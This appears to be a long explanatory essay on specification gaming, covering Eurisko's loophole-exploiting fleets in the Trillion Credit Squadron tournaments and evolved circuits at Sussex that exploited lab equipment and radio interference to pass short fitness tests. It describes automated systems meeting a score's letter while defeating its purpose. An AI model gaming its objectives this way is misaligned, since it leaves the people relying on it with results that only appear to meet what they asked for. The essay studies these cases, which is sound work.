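After Eurisko discovered the lifeboat, it looked for a ship that could destroy one. By Lenat's account, the ship it found had no armour, very slow engines, the best available targeting computer and one enormous particle accelerator. Players usually ignored this weapon because its beam glanced off heavy armour, but it was easy to aim and a lifeboat had no armour. Any normal warship would have destroyed such a ship quickly, so it was worth buying only in case another player had found the same loophole, and nobody had. The Queller in the printed list seems to be this ship, but its armour rating there is 11, against 18 for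 the main ships and the Wasps, so the final versions were less fragile than Lenat's description suggests.

### Fuel tanks for a single journey

Lenat mentions another loophole in passing. The main ship's internal tanks held 555 tons of fuel, far too little for the required jump, so it carried another 5,550 tons in external tanks that it could drop. With these attached, the ship had a jump rating of 3, which satisfied the rules, and an agility of 1. Dropping them raised its agility to 2 but left it unable to travel to another star.

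Eurisko's ships closely resemble the water chair in the furniture example. The firm weighed the chair empty and tested it full, and each ship met the travel requirement with its tanks and fought without them. A real navy would want its ships to be able to come home. In the 1995 discussion, one player points out that an enemy could withdraw and wait about 30 days for the stranded fleet to run out of power.

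The drop tanks may have been Lenat's idea rather than the program's. A player called Carlobrand interprets Lenat's own article this way in the discussion that Pete began.

All of these tricks worked at a real tournament, against opponents who knew the game and would have objected to an illegal move. The thread chair, by contrast, got its score from a rounding error in the simulator. Eurisko's simulator seems to have represented the rules accurately, and the loopholes were in the rules.

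### New rules and another strange fleet

GDW changed the rules before the 1982 tournament. Lenat says that they banned repairs, which made the lifeboat almost worthless, and that other changes made large weapons much cheaper. He told Johnson that the organisers announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. In 1981, a week would not have been long enough for the program to find a winning fleet.

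Not every change was necessarily aimed at Eurisko. One player in a thread begun by doomhunk, *Eurisko & Trillion Credit Squadron Tournaments*, recalls that GDW had announced some of the yearly settings several years ahead. Lenat may also have had some warning. A copy of Housman's draft, dated 4 February 1982, survives in the archive of Stanford files, in a directory labelled with Lenat's initials. It is a list of proposals, so it does not show what GDW adopted, but it does show what the organisers were worried about five months before the tournament:

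| Problem in 1981 | Housman's proposal |
|---|---|
| Some ships were impossible to hit | A roll of 12 always hits a fighter |
| Ships carried single batteries to absorb damage | A hit destroys a small battery outright |
| Repairs were unrealistically fast | Abolish repairs in tournaments |
| Players disagreed about which surviving ships to count | Count only ships that can still make a short jump |
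| Missiles weighed nothing and never ran out | Limit how many a ship can carry |

Many of the specific design rules that Eurisko had learned in 1981 were useless in 1982, but the advice to go nearly to extremes still applied. Following it, Eurisko quickly designed a ship with practically no defences, which became an important part of the new fleet. Most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour, the reverse of the year before. Players had jeered at the 1981 fleet for its lack of large weapons, and this time they jeered at the lack of armour too. Eurisko won again when its opponent in the final resigned without firing a shot, as had happened in 1981.

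Lenat writes that the new rules opened up different combinations to exploit, but he doesn't describe those combinations. Hobby Pages looked for a list of the 1982 fleet and could not find one. So there is good evidence that Eurisko adapted to the new rules, but much less about which loopholes, if any, it used to win under them.

Players have tried to supply the missing details. A later page of *Eurisko and TCS* credits Lenat with the idea of shooting his own slowest ship. This would make sense if the slowest ship set the whole fleet's agility and the more agile fleet could choose the fighting range. If 60 ships had an agility of 6 and damage reduced one of them to 3, the whole fleet would count as 3 until its owner destroyed that ship. Pete suspects that the 1982 fleet worked this way. His guess is reasonable, but neither Lenat's paper nor Johnson's article mentions it.

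If the guess is right, one of Housman's proposals would have made the trick easier. He wanted to let players abandon damaged ships during a battle, so a player could have dropped a slow ship without shooting it.

The draft contains a clearer example of a fix that creates a new problem. Housman proposed letting fast ships slip behind the enemy and sit between two enemy ships, where only those two could fire at them. A reader who signed as BE noted in the margin that a huge warship could hide between two tiny fighters. The proposal still had this loophole even though, according to Housman, players had already tried all his changes in consolation rounds and received them very well.

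Closing loopholes one at a time is difficult partly because rules can combine in so many ways. The lifeboat was harmful only in combination with the repair rule, which was much less harmful on its own. A book of 200 rules contains 19,900 pairs of rules, and each new rule adds at least 200 more. Most pairs don't interact in interesting ways, but nobody can check them all by hand. A rule change can also make a previously weak design worth using, and a search run under the old rules is unlikely to reveal it.

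One player in *What is a Safari Ship?*, another forum thread, suggests instead making each winning fleet travel to its next battle with whatever ships and fuel it had left. A fleet that relied on drop tanks would be stranded after its first victory, so the tournament wouldn't need a rule against them. This would make the contest more like real naval operations and would probably close some loopholes nobody has found yet. It would also make the tournament much harder to run over a weekend.

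GDW planned to ban drop tanks in 1983. Lenat wrote that he looked forward to the challenge, but he did not compete. He told Johnson that the organisers had threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again. The ban seems to have lasted, since Tom R quotes a correction to the published rules that prohibits fleets from relying on drop tanks to meet the jump requirement.

### Whose purpose did the fleets defeat?

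Whether the fleets were specification gaming depends on whose purpose counts. Lenat says his was to win the tournament, and he won it twice. To him, Eurisko's fleet was like the lattice chair, an ugly design that did what he wanted.

GDW's purpose is harder to establish, because the surviving evidence comes mostly from people outside GDW. Lenat says the designers expected fleets based on analogies with real navies, and that the tournament's directors were chagrined when his won. Several rules clearly stood for something real. The crew rule, for example, represented casualties, and two extra sailors should not make a ship immune to its first casualties. By that standard, the spare crew, the lifeboat, the single laser and the drop tanks were all specification gaming.

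Housman's draft suggests that the organisers also had the more practical aim of finishing the games. Some 1981 battles had run for more than 400 turns without a result, and Housman seems quite relaxed about "rocks" having beaten the traditional wedge-shaped warships. The lifeboat seriously threatened to keep games from finishing, because a player who had one could avoid losing for as long as the judges allowed, even though Eurisko's own battles were unusually short.

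Other players had come to have fun. One of them complains in doomhunk's thread that Lenat used his opponents as test subjects, and compares the experience to finding the New York Yankees in an office softball league. This complaint would apply even if the rules had contained no loopholes.

Players still disagree about whether the fleet was fair. In the thread Pete started, a player called jec10 argues that it violated "the principle, if not the letter" of the requirements and that the judges should have disqualified it. Carlobrand replies that the fleet followed the rules as written, and that realism is a strange standard for a game with unlimited missiles. Judges who rejected a legal design for breaking an unwritten principle would look biased, because they could use the same argument against any clever idea.

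Carlobrand is right that Lenat didn't cheat, but the fleet could still count as gaming the specification. Gaming in the strict sense requires a design to obey the written rules, so being legal doesn't rule it out.

A better argument against the label is that players of a competitive game are supposed to try to win within its rules, as AlphaGo did with Move 37. But Go doesn't represent anything, so a legal move can't be unrealistic, whereas Trillion Credit Squadron was both a contest and a simulation of naval combat. People can reasonably disagree about whether the contest or the simulation mattered more, and GDW may never have had to choose between them before Eurisko's fleet.

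The answer also differs between parts of the fleet. The 75 armoured ships won most of the battles with a strategy that, apart from the spare weapons, would make sense outside the game. The lifeboats never fought in the tournament, but they decided the final. Pete thinks the judges should have disallowed them and made the two fleets fight, and that Lenat might have won anyway.

Whether Eurisko's fleet was a good result depends on what the customer wanted. A navy that had asked for a real fleet would have had good reason to complain about receiving asteroids that couldn't get home. If GDW had asked for help finding faults in its rules, the loopholes would have been what it wanted. A player in *What is a Safari Ship?* describes Eurisko's work this way, as that of a "red team", a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses.

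### Did a lack of common sense help?

Lenat thought the game suited Eurisko because it was unrealistic, and he did not think the program had discovered much about naval warfare. Human players borrowed ideas from real fleets, which led them to sensible designs and away from strange ones. Eurisko had no common sense, so it made few assumptions about what a good fleet should look like.

Eurisko's lack of common sense can explain why it tried odd designs. A person who has seen pictures of battleships is unlikely to try a fleet of slow asteroids, and even less likely to wonder what happens if a warship carries two more sailors than it needs. But Eurisko did begin with a preconception, because Lenat gave it a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. It needed simulated battles to determine which designs were good, and it abandoned the conventional fleet after modified fleets kept beating it.

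Eurisko's lack of common sense was an advantage only because the tournament judged fleets by the same rules as the simulator. A designer with common sense would have known that ships should be able to get home, but knowing this was no help in the tournament.

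## How much of Eurisko's success belonged to the program

Eurisko's lack of common sense can explain its success only if the program designed the fleets. Lenat, who had common sense, checked its work every morning. Most of the evidence about who found what comes from the paper Lenat submitted in August 1982, a month after the second tournament.

### What Lenat claimed

Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. He doesn't explain how he reached these figures, so they are best read as an impression. They also cover the whole win, which took more than designing ships. Lenat typed in the rules of the game, played the matches, and talked his last opponent of 1981 into surrendering.

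Lenat gives the program much more credit for the designs themselves. By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the significance of most of them. He recognised the significance of the rest, and he caught faulty rules that Eurisko would have taken a very long time to correct. So he did not mean by the 60% that he had designed most of the fleet.

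Random changes produce many odd ships, and an odd ship becomes a discovery only when a person or a rule recognises it as useful. For the lifeboat, this meant noticing that one tiny ship had saved an otherwise terrible fleet from complete defeat. Lenat writes that its usefulness "was apprehended", which leaves open whether he or the program apprehended it.

### Reviews every twelve hours

Lenat reviewed the heuristics about every 12 hours of machine time, removing some and rewarding others. In 1,300 hours of computing, that would be about a hundred reviews, or fewer if several machines ran at once.

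Lenat's reviews made him part of the evaluator, because a heuristic's rating depended partly on how well its fleets fought and partly on his opinion of it. He could therefore have steered the search towards designs he already favoured and away from good rules he didn't understand.

Lenat's reviews could not have steered Eurisko very far, because its fleets still had to win their simulated battles. The reviews probably had more effect on speed, since a bad heuristic could waste days of computing. So there is little support for the claim that Eurisko would have found the same fleet in the same time if Lenat had left it alone.

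### What Lenat supplied at the start

The starting fleet is evidence that the program deserves credit. Lenat began with a conventional fleet of large ships and ended with a very different one. If he had started with small armoured ships, Eurisko would have had little left to discover. The starting fleet did help by giving Eurisko a legal design to alter in a game with many constraints.

The contribution of the vocabulary Lenat supplied is harder to assess. He says that Eurisko used no new techniques to learn rules from battles, and he attributes its apparent power to a representation especially well suited to rules about designing ships for this game. Lenat had spent years finding representations in which small changes made sense, so some of what looks like learning by the program was his preparation.

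Lenat may also have supplied some ship designs. His list of the 146 concepts he typed in includes three called Juggernaut, Missler and Scooter, which he doesn't explain. They could be types of ship, but that is only a guess from the names. If so, and if the Scooter was small and fast, the lifeboat may have been a variation on something Lenat had already thought of.

### A good simulator and a skilled user?

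In online discussions, sceptics have suggested that Eurisko's heuristics had little to do with the wins. A battle took hours to play by hand, mostly because players had to roll dice and look up the results. Any program that did this work would have let its user watch thousands of battles and notice what won. One commenter compares this to the board game Risk, where the value of controlling Australia early became much easier to see once people could play quickly on a computer.

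The sceptics also point out that many players came to the tournament to role-play, whereas Lenat came to win. Some think even 40% is too much credit for the program, because Lenat was promoting it.

Others are impressed that Eurisko achieved so much on such slow computers. It also did better than the publisher's linear model, but that result is equally consistent with the sceptics' view that a good simulator was enough.

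The second tournament is somewhat better evidence for the heuristics. Eurisko's advice to choose nearly extreme designs remained useful after the rules changed, while many of its specific findings did not. But Lenat also knew the advice and could have applied it himself.

The most direct evidence comes from a different experiment, in which Eurisko simulated the evolution of animals. Lenat reports that the animals hardly improved under random mutation but improved quickly when heuristics guided the changes. For instance, Eurisko found that when an animal improved while losing some ability to fight, it had usually also become more sensitive to nearby predators. It then made mutations in fighting ability more likely to come with mutations in sensitivity to predators. With rules like this, an animal could gain thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation.

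Lenat gives no figures for this comparison and reports no similar one for the fleets. A plain evolutionary algorithm, like the one in the chair example, could probably have followed the trends towards more ships and heavier armour, since each step improved the results a little. It might also have found the lifeboat by chance, as Eurisko did. One commenter has proposed testing this by designing a fleet with standard evolutionary methods, but the proposal does not seem to have led to a result.

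If a plain search found an equally good fleet, Eurisko's fleet would still be an example of automated search exploiting loopholes in written rules, but it would no longer be good evidence that Eurisko succeeded because it could learn heuristics.

### The argument over AM

The best-known outside examination of Lenat's methods was of AM, his earlier program, which had started with sets and reached prime numbers. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that much AI research consisted of building large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left other researchers little to build on. They chose AM as their example because its performance was impressive but its techniques remained obscure.

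Many of Ritchie and Hanna's specific questions were about gaps in Lenat's description of AM. For example, some of AM's rules applied only "after trying to" do something else, and they asked how a rule could check what AM had already tried. In a draft reply, Lenat explained that AM ran the relevant rules twice and kept a detailed trace of its work on each task.

They also asked what Lenat meant when he said he had blended rules together in the code. He answered that he had often written several related rules as one block of Lisp. AM had 243 heuristics in his English description but only about 150 in the code, some of them very large.

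Lenat had also used the word "hack" for some of the code, which could suggest shortcuts that led AM to results he already wanted. He said he had meant knowledge about writing programs in his version of Lisp, not knowledge specific to mathematics.

Lenat admitted that his description of AM was somewhat sloppy, and he strongly agreed with Ritchie and Hanna's general point. But he argued that it could not have been too sloppy, because they had correctly guessed many of the missing details. That is a weak defence, since only someone who knew the code could confirm the guesses. Other researchers needed to know what was in the large blocks of code to judge how much AM had discovered and how much Lenat had built in.

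Lenat and Brown's reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, appeared in the same issue. It gives much of the credit for AM's success to the close match between Lisp and mathematics. Lenat and Brown ask where the meaning of the discoveries "really resides", which is a fair question because AM altered code and people recognised the results as mathematics. Their explanation moves some of the credit from the heuristics to the people who designed Lisp and chose to use it.

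### How AM reached numbers

It can be hard to separate the program's work from its author's, as the step from sets to numbers shows. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) examines the heuristic behind that step, which Lenat called CANONIZE. It took a strict test and a looser version of it, then looked for a way to rewrite objects so that any two that passed the loose test would also pass the strict one.

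AM's strict test was whether two lists were equal, and its loose test was whether they were the same size. CANONIZE replaced every element with the symbol T, so lists of the same size became equal. For example, (cat, dog) and (red, blue) both became (T, T), which can stand for the number two. AM produced a collection of such lists, and Lenat named it "Numbers".

Haase reports that AM used CANONIZE only this once. The heuristic recognised only a few simple kinds of change to a list, such as reordering or replacing its elements, so it could do nothing more with the numbers it had produced. Haase concludes that a discovery program should be designed to work on its own results. But because CANONIZE worked only once, at the most important step, it also seems possible that Lenat wrote it with that step in mind.

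### Would simpler methods have worked?

Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, complained that Lenat had offered three explanations for AM's successes and limits without rigorously testing any of them. Lenat had first emphasised the heuristics and then the representation. In 1987, he and Edward Feigenbaum decided that the main limit on AM and Eurisko was their lack of general knowledge about the world. In 1983, however, Lenat had thought that a lack of common sense helped Eurisko in the fleet game. Both could be true, since general knowledge is much more useful in the real world than in a game with unrealistic rules.

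Dietterich suspected that neither the heuristics nor Lisp mattered much. He thought AM's basic operations produced so many interesting concepts that a program could find them by trying everything. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had already written a program that did something like this. It applied a set of operations by brute force and rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and several other concepts without altering the internal code of the concepts it started with.

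In an earlier paper also called *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) accepts that brute force would eventually have found some of AM's results. Multiplication was one step from AM's starting definitions, and the operation that finds a number's divisors was five steps away. He thinks AM's real achievement was to define numbers and primes along the way and mark them as interesting, which guided its later search.

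Shen's results and Haase's argument are compatible. A brute-force program can produce logarithms without marking them as more important than its other results, and a person who already knows about logarithms can pick them out. To credit a program with the whole discovery, we would need to know that it could distinguish the good results from the rest. We also don't know whether Eurisko could do this with the lifeboat.

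### Rebuilding Eurisko

Haase came closest to checking Lenat's work independently. He spoke with Lenat and spent some hours using Eurisko at Xerox PARC, the research centre where Lenat ran it, so at least one outside researcher saw the program work. He then built his own version, Cyrano, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The first version of Cyrano copied most of Eurisko's control structure and representation, and Haase reports that it duplicated about half of AM's reported performance. This is decent evidence that Lenat's published methods could produce results without his private code. It is unclear why Cyrano did not duplicate the other half. Some of AM's results may have depended on details that Lenat never published, or the prototype may have been unfinished.

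Haase reported no attempt to reproduce the fleets. He later redesigned Cyrano and dropped Eurisko's practice of giving every task a priority. He continued to study automated discovery in his doctoral thesis, *Invention and exploration in discovery* (Haase, 1990), written under Marvin Minsky.

### The recovered code

For about forty years, outsiders could not check the original Eurisko program. According to White_Flame, Lenat shared little of its code at the time and later said he had not kept a copy. However, Stanford University's libraries hold a printout of AM's code from December 1975, catalogued as *AM coding in Interlisp* (Lenat, 1975).

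The digital files turned up in November 2023. White_Flame noticed that Lenat had listed the names of AM's files in his thesis and told readers which ones to take if they wanted to "steal" the program. A search for those names led to SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. A password had protected Lenat's files until his death earlier that year, so previous searches had missed them.

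The files included AM, Eurisko and material related to the fleet game. White_Flame has since published them, with the AM files in a collection called *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*. AM had its own area of the archive, but the Eurisko and game files were mixed together and took more work to identify.

Another enthusiast, seveno4, then got Eurisko running, almost unchanged, in Medley, a modern version of the Lisp system Lenat used. The published instructions explain how to load the program, turn on its graphics and choose how much it prints. They do not report that it has rediscovered any mathematics, learned any useful heuristics or designed any fleets. The recovery shows that a working Eurisko survives, but it has not yet confirmed the program's best-known results.

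The surviving files may also differ from the program that designed the fleets. Lenat did that work on Xerox machines, but the archive came from Stanford. A programmer who later worked for him remembers that Lenat's copy at Xerox was a saved image of the computer's memory, which he had been modifying continuously for three years. It contained forgotten data that could affect the program unpredictably, and the programmer believes no copy remains.

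If the game files in the recovered code are complete enough, someone could give Eurisko the original twenty-ship fleet, let it run for 1,300 hours without removing any heuristics, and then repeat the run with random changes only. If the first run found something like the 1981 fleet and the second did not, the heuristics would deserve much of the credit.

### How the story changed

Accounts of Eurisko soon began to leave out Lenat's share of the credit. In March 1984, Allen wrote in *EURISKO/AM review* that Eurisko had won two national tournaments. He cited the paper in which Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit, but did not mention that figure. Game players tend to credit Lenat with the wins instead. *eurisko lives*, a thread on a Traveller forum about the recovered code, describes the wins as Lenat's and the fleets as computer-generated, which is closer to Lenat's own account.

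The writer Malcolm Gladwell brought the story to a much larger audience in 2009 with "How David Beats Goliath", an article in *The New Yorker*. He interviewed Lenat, but the result differs from the 1983 paper in several ways:

| | Lenat, 1983 | Gladwell, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat's guidance | Reviewed the heuristics about every 12 hours | Gave Eurisko no advice or direction |
| Computing | 1,300 hours, on one or more machines overnight | A hundred machines, ten hours a night for about a month |
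| 1981 ships | Slow, with heavy armour and many small weapons | Immobile, with no defence and powerful weapons |
| 1982 ships | Very fast, with no armour | Sank themselves if damaged, to keep the fleet agile |

The later figures imply about 30,000 hours of computing, more than twenty times the total that Lenat reported in 1983.

The 2009 description of the first fleet seems to combine the slow ships of 1981 with the unarmoured ships of 1982. Gladwell attributes the description to Lenat, who probably confused the two fleets when he recalled them, 28 years after the first. The mistake had some basis, since even the armoured ships of 1981 sank in large numbers. But the 1983 paper, which is much better evidence, and the published list of the 1981 fleet both show heavy armour.

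Gladwell's article also appears to be the earliest dated source for the claim that the 1982 fleet sank its own damaged ships. In his account, which again comes from Lenat, the new rules rewarded a fleet's agility, damaged ships reduced it, and Eurisko restored the fleet's agility by having those ships sink themselves.

The story could be true, since Lenat was there and the speed of the 1982 ships suggests that agility mattered that year. But neither his 1983 paper nor Johnson's 1984 article mentions the trick. The paper even mentions the two extra crew members, so it would be odd to leave out something this striking. The same interview also seems to be wrong about the first fleet's armour. Without a contemporary source, the self-sinking ships are best treated as a late recollection. They did not decide the 1982 final, because the opponent resigned before anyone fired.

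The accounts also disagree about whose idea it was. Gladwell's article credits Eurisko, while one of the players' discussions credits Lenat.

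## Evolved circuits that used their surroundings

Eurisko tested its fleets in simulated battles, and NASA's program scored its antennas in a simulator. A simulator contains only the effects programmed into it, so a design can't exploit any others. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex removed this limit by scoring electronic circuits on real hardware. A circuit evolved this way can't exploit a simulator's mistakes, but it can come to depend on its physical surroundings, including the temperature, a measuring instrument or a computer on the next desk.

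### A tone detector without a clock

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson describes evolving a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The circuit was meant to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. He evolved it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose cells a computer can reconnect by loading a string of bits. He used a 10-by-10 block of cells in one corner of the chip, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

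An engineer would normally time the incoming wave with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while even the 10 kHz wave takes about 20,000 times as long to complete one cycle. Many people thought the task was impossible.

To score a circuit, the equipment played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage during each burst. The fitness function was:

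fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts) |

The vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't matter, so a circuit could use high voltage for either tone. Thompson made the constants k₁ and k₂ differ by 0.7% so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. With equal constants, these useless circuits got a small positive score because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, and the search could not move on to better ones.

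Thompson had also tried a test that checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a digital 0 and 1. It failed because it gave no credit for small improvements. The final formula gave that credit and still measured what he wanted, a difference between the responses to the two tones.

Each test took five seconds, and the whole search took two to three weeks. The best of the 50 random circuits in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit roughly copied the input. By about generation 4,100, Thompson could see no errors on his oscilloscope, an instrument that displays a voltage as it changes.

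### Disconnected cells that still mattered

Thompson then tried to find out which of the 100 cells the circuit needed. Only about half had any connected path to the output. A program chose cells at random, one at a time, and held each cell's output at a constant value, undoing the change if performance fell. This left a working core of 32 cells, some of which had no connected path to the output.

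Holding one of the disconnected cells in the top left corner at a constant value caused only a few stray pulses or a short delay. Doing the same to one at the bottom right made the circuit perform much worse, although that cell's function output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Lehman and colleagues mention only electromagnetic coupling, and state it as fact.

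Later tests partly explained the disconnected cells. They lay on or beside the routes of signals whose timing was critical, so they probably adjusted the delays slightly. The timing mechanism was harder to explain. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the whole circuit settled into a fixed state and appeared to do nothing. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output correctly reflected how long the input had been high. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell (2002) suggest that the circuit may have relied on parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of parts of a chip to store a little charge.

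### How fragile was it?

Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited peculiarities of one chip. Thompson measured a milder dependence on temperature. At 31.2°C, the circuit had a wide margin for error, with a steady output of 0 volts for frequencies below 1.6 kHz and 5 volts for those above 4.5 kHz. Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0°C with a light bulb, and the output for the higher tone dropped to zero for a small fraction of the time. When he opened the windows on a cool evening and the chip cooled to 23.5°C, the output for the lower tone had similar brief errors.

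The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range it was exposed to during evolution, and Thompson thought it unreasonable to expect more. Commercial chips have to work over a much wider range, usually about 60 degrees either side of normal, compared with 5 for this circuit (Layzell, 1998, *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*).

Thompson also moved the final population to another part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but a different member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

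The tone detector is therefore more like ST5-3-10, which suited only the original orbit, than like the thread chair. It did the task it was scored on, under the conditions used for scoring.

### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, built an "evolvable motherboard" for evolving circuits from separate transistors. It had about 1,500 electronic switches, which could connect plug-in components in almost any arrangement. Bird and Layzell describe an experiment that used ten transistors to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, with a target frequency of 25 kHz. Engineers usually set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor and a resistor. Large capacitors are difficult to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted to do without them.

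In early runs, he rewarded only the frequency and amplitude (the strength) of an oscillation. This didn't work, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates and so nearly every circuit got the same score. He therefore began to reward the amplitude of any output, even noise. The new fitness function was:

- If f is above 60 Hz: fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)
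- Otherwise: fitness = a

Here a is the amplitude, f is the average frequency, f_target is 25 kHz, and f_max and f_min are the highest and lowest of the 20 frequency readings. The ratio of these two readings is 1 if the frequency is perfectly steady. The 60 Hz limit meant that a circuit got no credit for picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, so Layzell had foreseen one kind of interference.

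The equipment waited 5 milliseconds for the circuit to settle and then took readings over 2 milliseconds, enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency. A converter turned the frequency into a voltage, with 3 volts representing 25 kHz, or 0.12 volts per kHz. Bird and Layzell call the converter's constant k, so this is presumably the k in the formula.

The table applies the formula to invented readings that fit their description, with amplitude in volts:

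| | True oscillator | Radio, 2 ms test | Same radio, longer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude (a) | 0.10 V | 0.03 V | 0.03 V |
| Average frequency | 24.9 kHz | 24 kHz | 24 kHz |
| Lowest and highest readings | 24.8 and 25.0 kHz | 23.5 and 24.5 kHz | 10 and 40 kHz |
| Steadiness (f_min / f_max) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Fitness | 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.99 × 24.9 = 3.06 | 0.03 + 0.12 × 0.96 × 24 = 2.79 | 0.03 + 0.12 × 0.25 × 24 = 0.75 |

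Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators, with frequencies within 1% of the target and amplitudes of at least 100 millivolts. They were the first oscillators evolved on hardware to reach their target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope they showed only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly changing frequency. They were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, which happened to be steady enough for 2 milliseconds. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. They connected to the rest of the circuit through a switch that was turned off, and the switch's very high resistance let the circuit respond to tiny signals. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near.

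Bird and Layzell attribute the radios to the reward for amplifiers, which is only part of the explanation. The converter could not register a signal weaker than 10 millivolts, so a circuit had to amplify something before its frequency could count. The reward for amplitude led the search to circuits that did this. But in the worked example, amplitude contributes only 0.03 of the radio's 2.79 points. Almost all the rest comes from a frequency that looked steady because the test was so short.

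A longer test would have exposed these radios, but not every possible one. If a computer had emitted a perfectly steady 25 kHz signal, a circuit that received it would have passed a test of any length. Exposing that circuit would have required switching off the computer or moving the board to another room.

The true oscillators generated their own signal, as Layzell wanted, but their frequency changed by as much as 30% when he replaced the transistors with others of the same type. A simulation that included the expected parasitic capacitance did not oscillate. A manufacturer therefore could not have built these circuits from a diagram and expected them to oscillate at 25 kHz.

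### How the story spread

The radio soon became better known than the oscillators. Graham-Rowe (2002) wrote in New Scientist's *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* that a circuit had stunned engineers by turning itself into a radio receiver. Layzell was more amused than stunned, and in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) he compared the experience to watching a child solve a common problem in an original way.

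Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* leaves out the ten successful runs, so it sounds as if the experiment never evolved an oscillator. It also credits the work to Duke University, perhaps because Duke's website has a copy of the paper. Bird worked at Sussex, and by 2002 Layzell was at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol.

People also confuse this radio with NASA's evolved antenna, since both involve evolution and radio waves. They were separate projects by different people, and Salon's article describes them that way. NASA asked for an antenna and got one that met most of its requirements, whereas the circuits that received radio waves had failed at Layzell's task, which was to oscillate. NASA's antenna also could not have come to rely on a laboratory computer as those circuits did, because its simulator did not include one.

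### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

Layzell had seen a circuit use laboratory equipment before. In 1998 he evolved a NOT gate, a digital circuit whose output is high when its input is low, and vice versa. The best design worked almost perfectly, although it had no connection to the 0-volt line that would normally complete the circuit. It completed the circuit through the oscilloscope Layzell had attached to watch the output, and it stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope.

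The gate needed the oscilloscope connected to it in order to work, but adding one cheap resistor would probably have removed that need. An oscilloscope's input behaves roughly like a 10-million-ohm resistor, and Bird and Layzell report that a simulated version of the circuit worked with a resistance in place of the instrument. The design did not depend on particular transistors, since Layzell swapped in other sets and got almost the same scores.

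Some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good power supplies and heavy filtering. The tiny electrical disturbance from unplugging the iron was apparently enough to stop them. They didn't need the iron to run, since Bird and Layzell found that a circuit worked again after they reloaded it, whether the iron was on or off.

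The circuit did not oscillate if the computer set the switches in a different order while loading it. Bird and Layzell suspect that it needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only the original order produced. Every test during evolution began the same way and ended within milliseconds, so the score did not measure whether an oscillator would run for a year or stop at the first disturbance.

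### What the tests failed to measure

Measuring instruments can also introduce errors. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), a paper from Bell Labs, describes oscillators evolved on an FPGA that appeared to match their target frequencies because of aliasing. Aliasing occurs when an instrument takes readings too slowly to follow a signal. For example, an instrument that takes 8,000 readings a second gets the same readings from a 7 kHz wave as from a 1 kHz one. The Bell Labs circuits ran at a multiple of the target frequency but were scored as if they had matched it. Layzell's converter prevented this error by measuring frequency directly.

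*Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes an evolved oscillator with a different flaw. Circuits were scored on how close their pulse count over one second came to a target. The winning circuit produced about the right number of pulses but at irregular intervals, and in repeated measurements its frequency was off by as much as 100 Hz. Layzell's formula would have penalised this irregularity, because it multiplied the frequency part of the score by a measure of steadiness.

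These failures have different causes, although several circuits combine more than one:

| Circuit | Main weakness of the test | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone detector | Too narrow a range of conditions | Try other chips and temperatures |
| Radio | Too short, with a reward for amplifying noise | Measure for several seconds, then switch off nearby computers |
| NOT gate | Too narrow a range of conditions | Unplug the oscilloscope |
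| Oscillator stopped by the soldering iron | Too short, and too narrow a range of conditions | Switch other equipment on and off during the test |
| Bell Labs oscillators | Measured the wrong quantity (an aliased frequency) | Take readings faster |
| Pulse oscillator | Rewarded the wrong quantity (a count of pulses) | Measure the gaps between pulses |

Only the last two would have required the equipment to measure something different. The tone detector and the NOT gate gave the right outputs during their tests, so rewriting their fitness functions would have achieved little without new test conditions. The radio's formula already penalised an unsteady frequency, so a better test would have helped more than a better formula.

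### Did the circuit build a sensor?

Bird and Layzell consider the radio valuable as well as funny, arguing that it was only the second device ever to construct a new kind of sensor for itself, roughly as natural evolution does. Their biological example is the mammalian ear, whose tiny sound-transmitting bones evolved from bones that once supported gills and later jaws.

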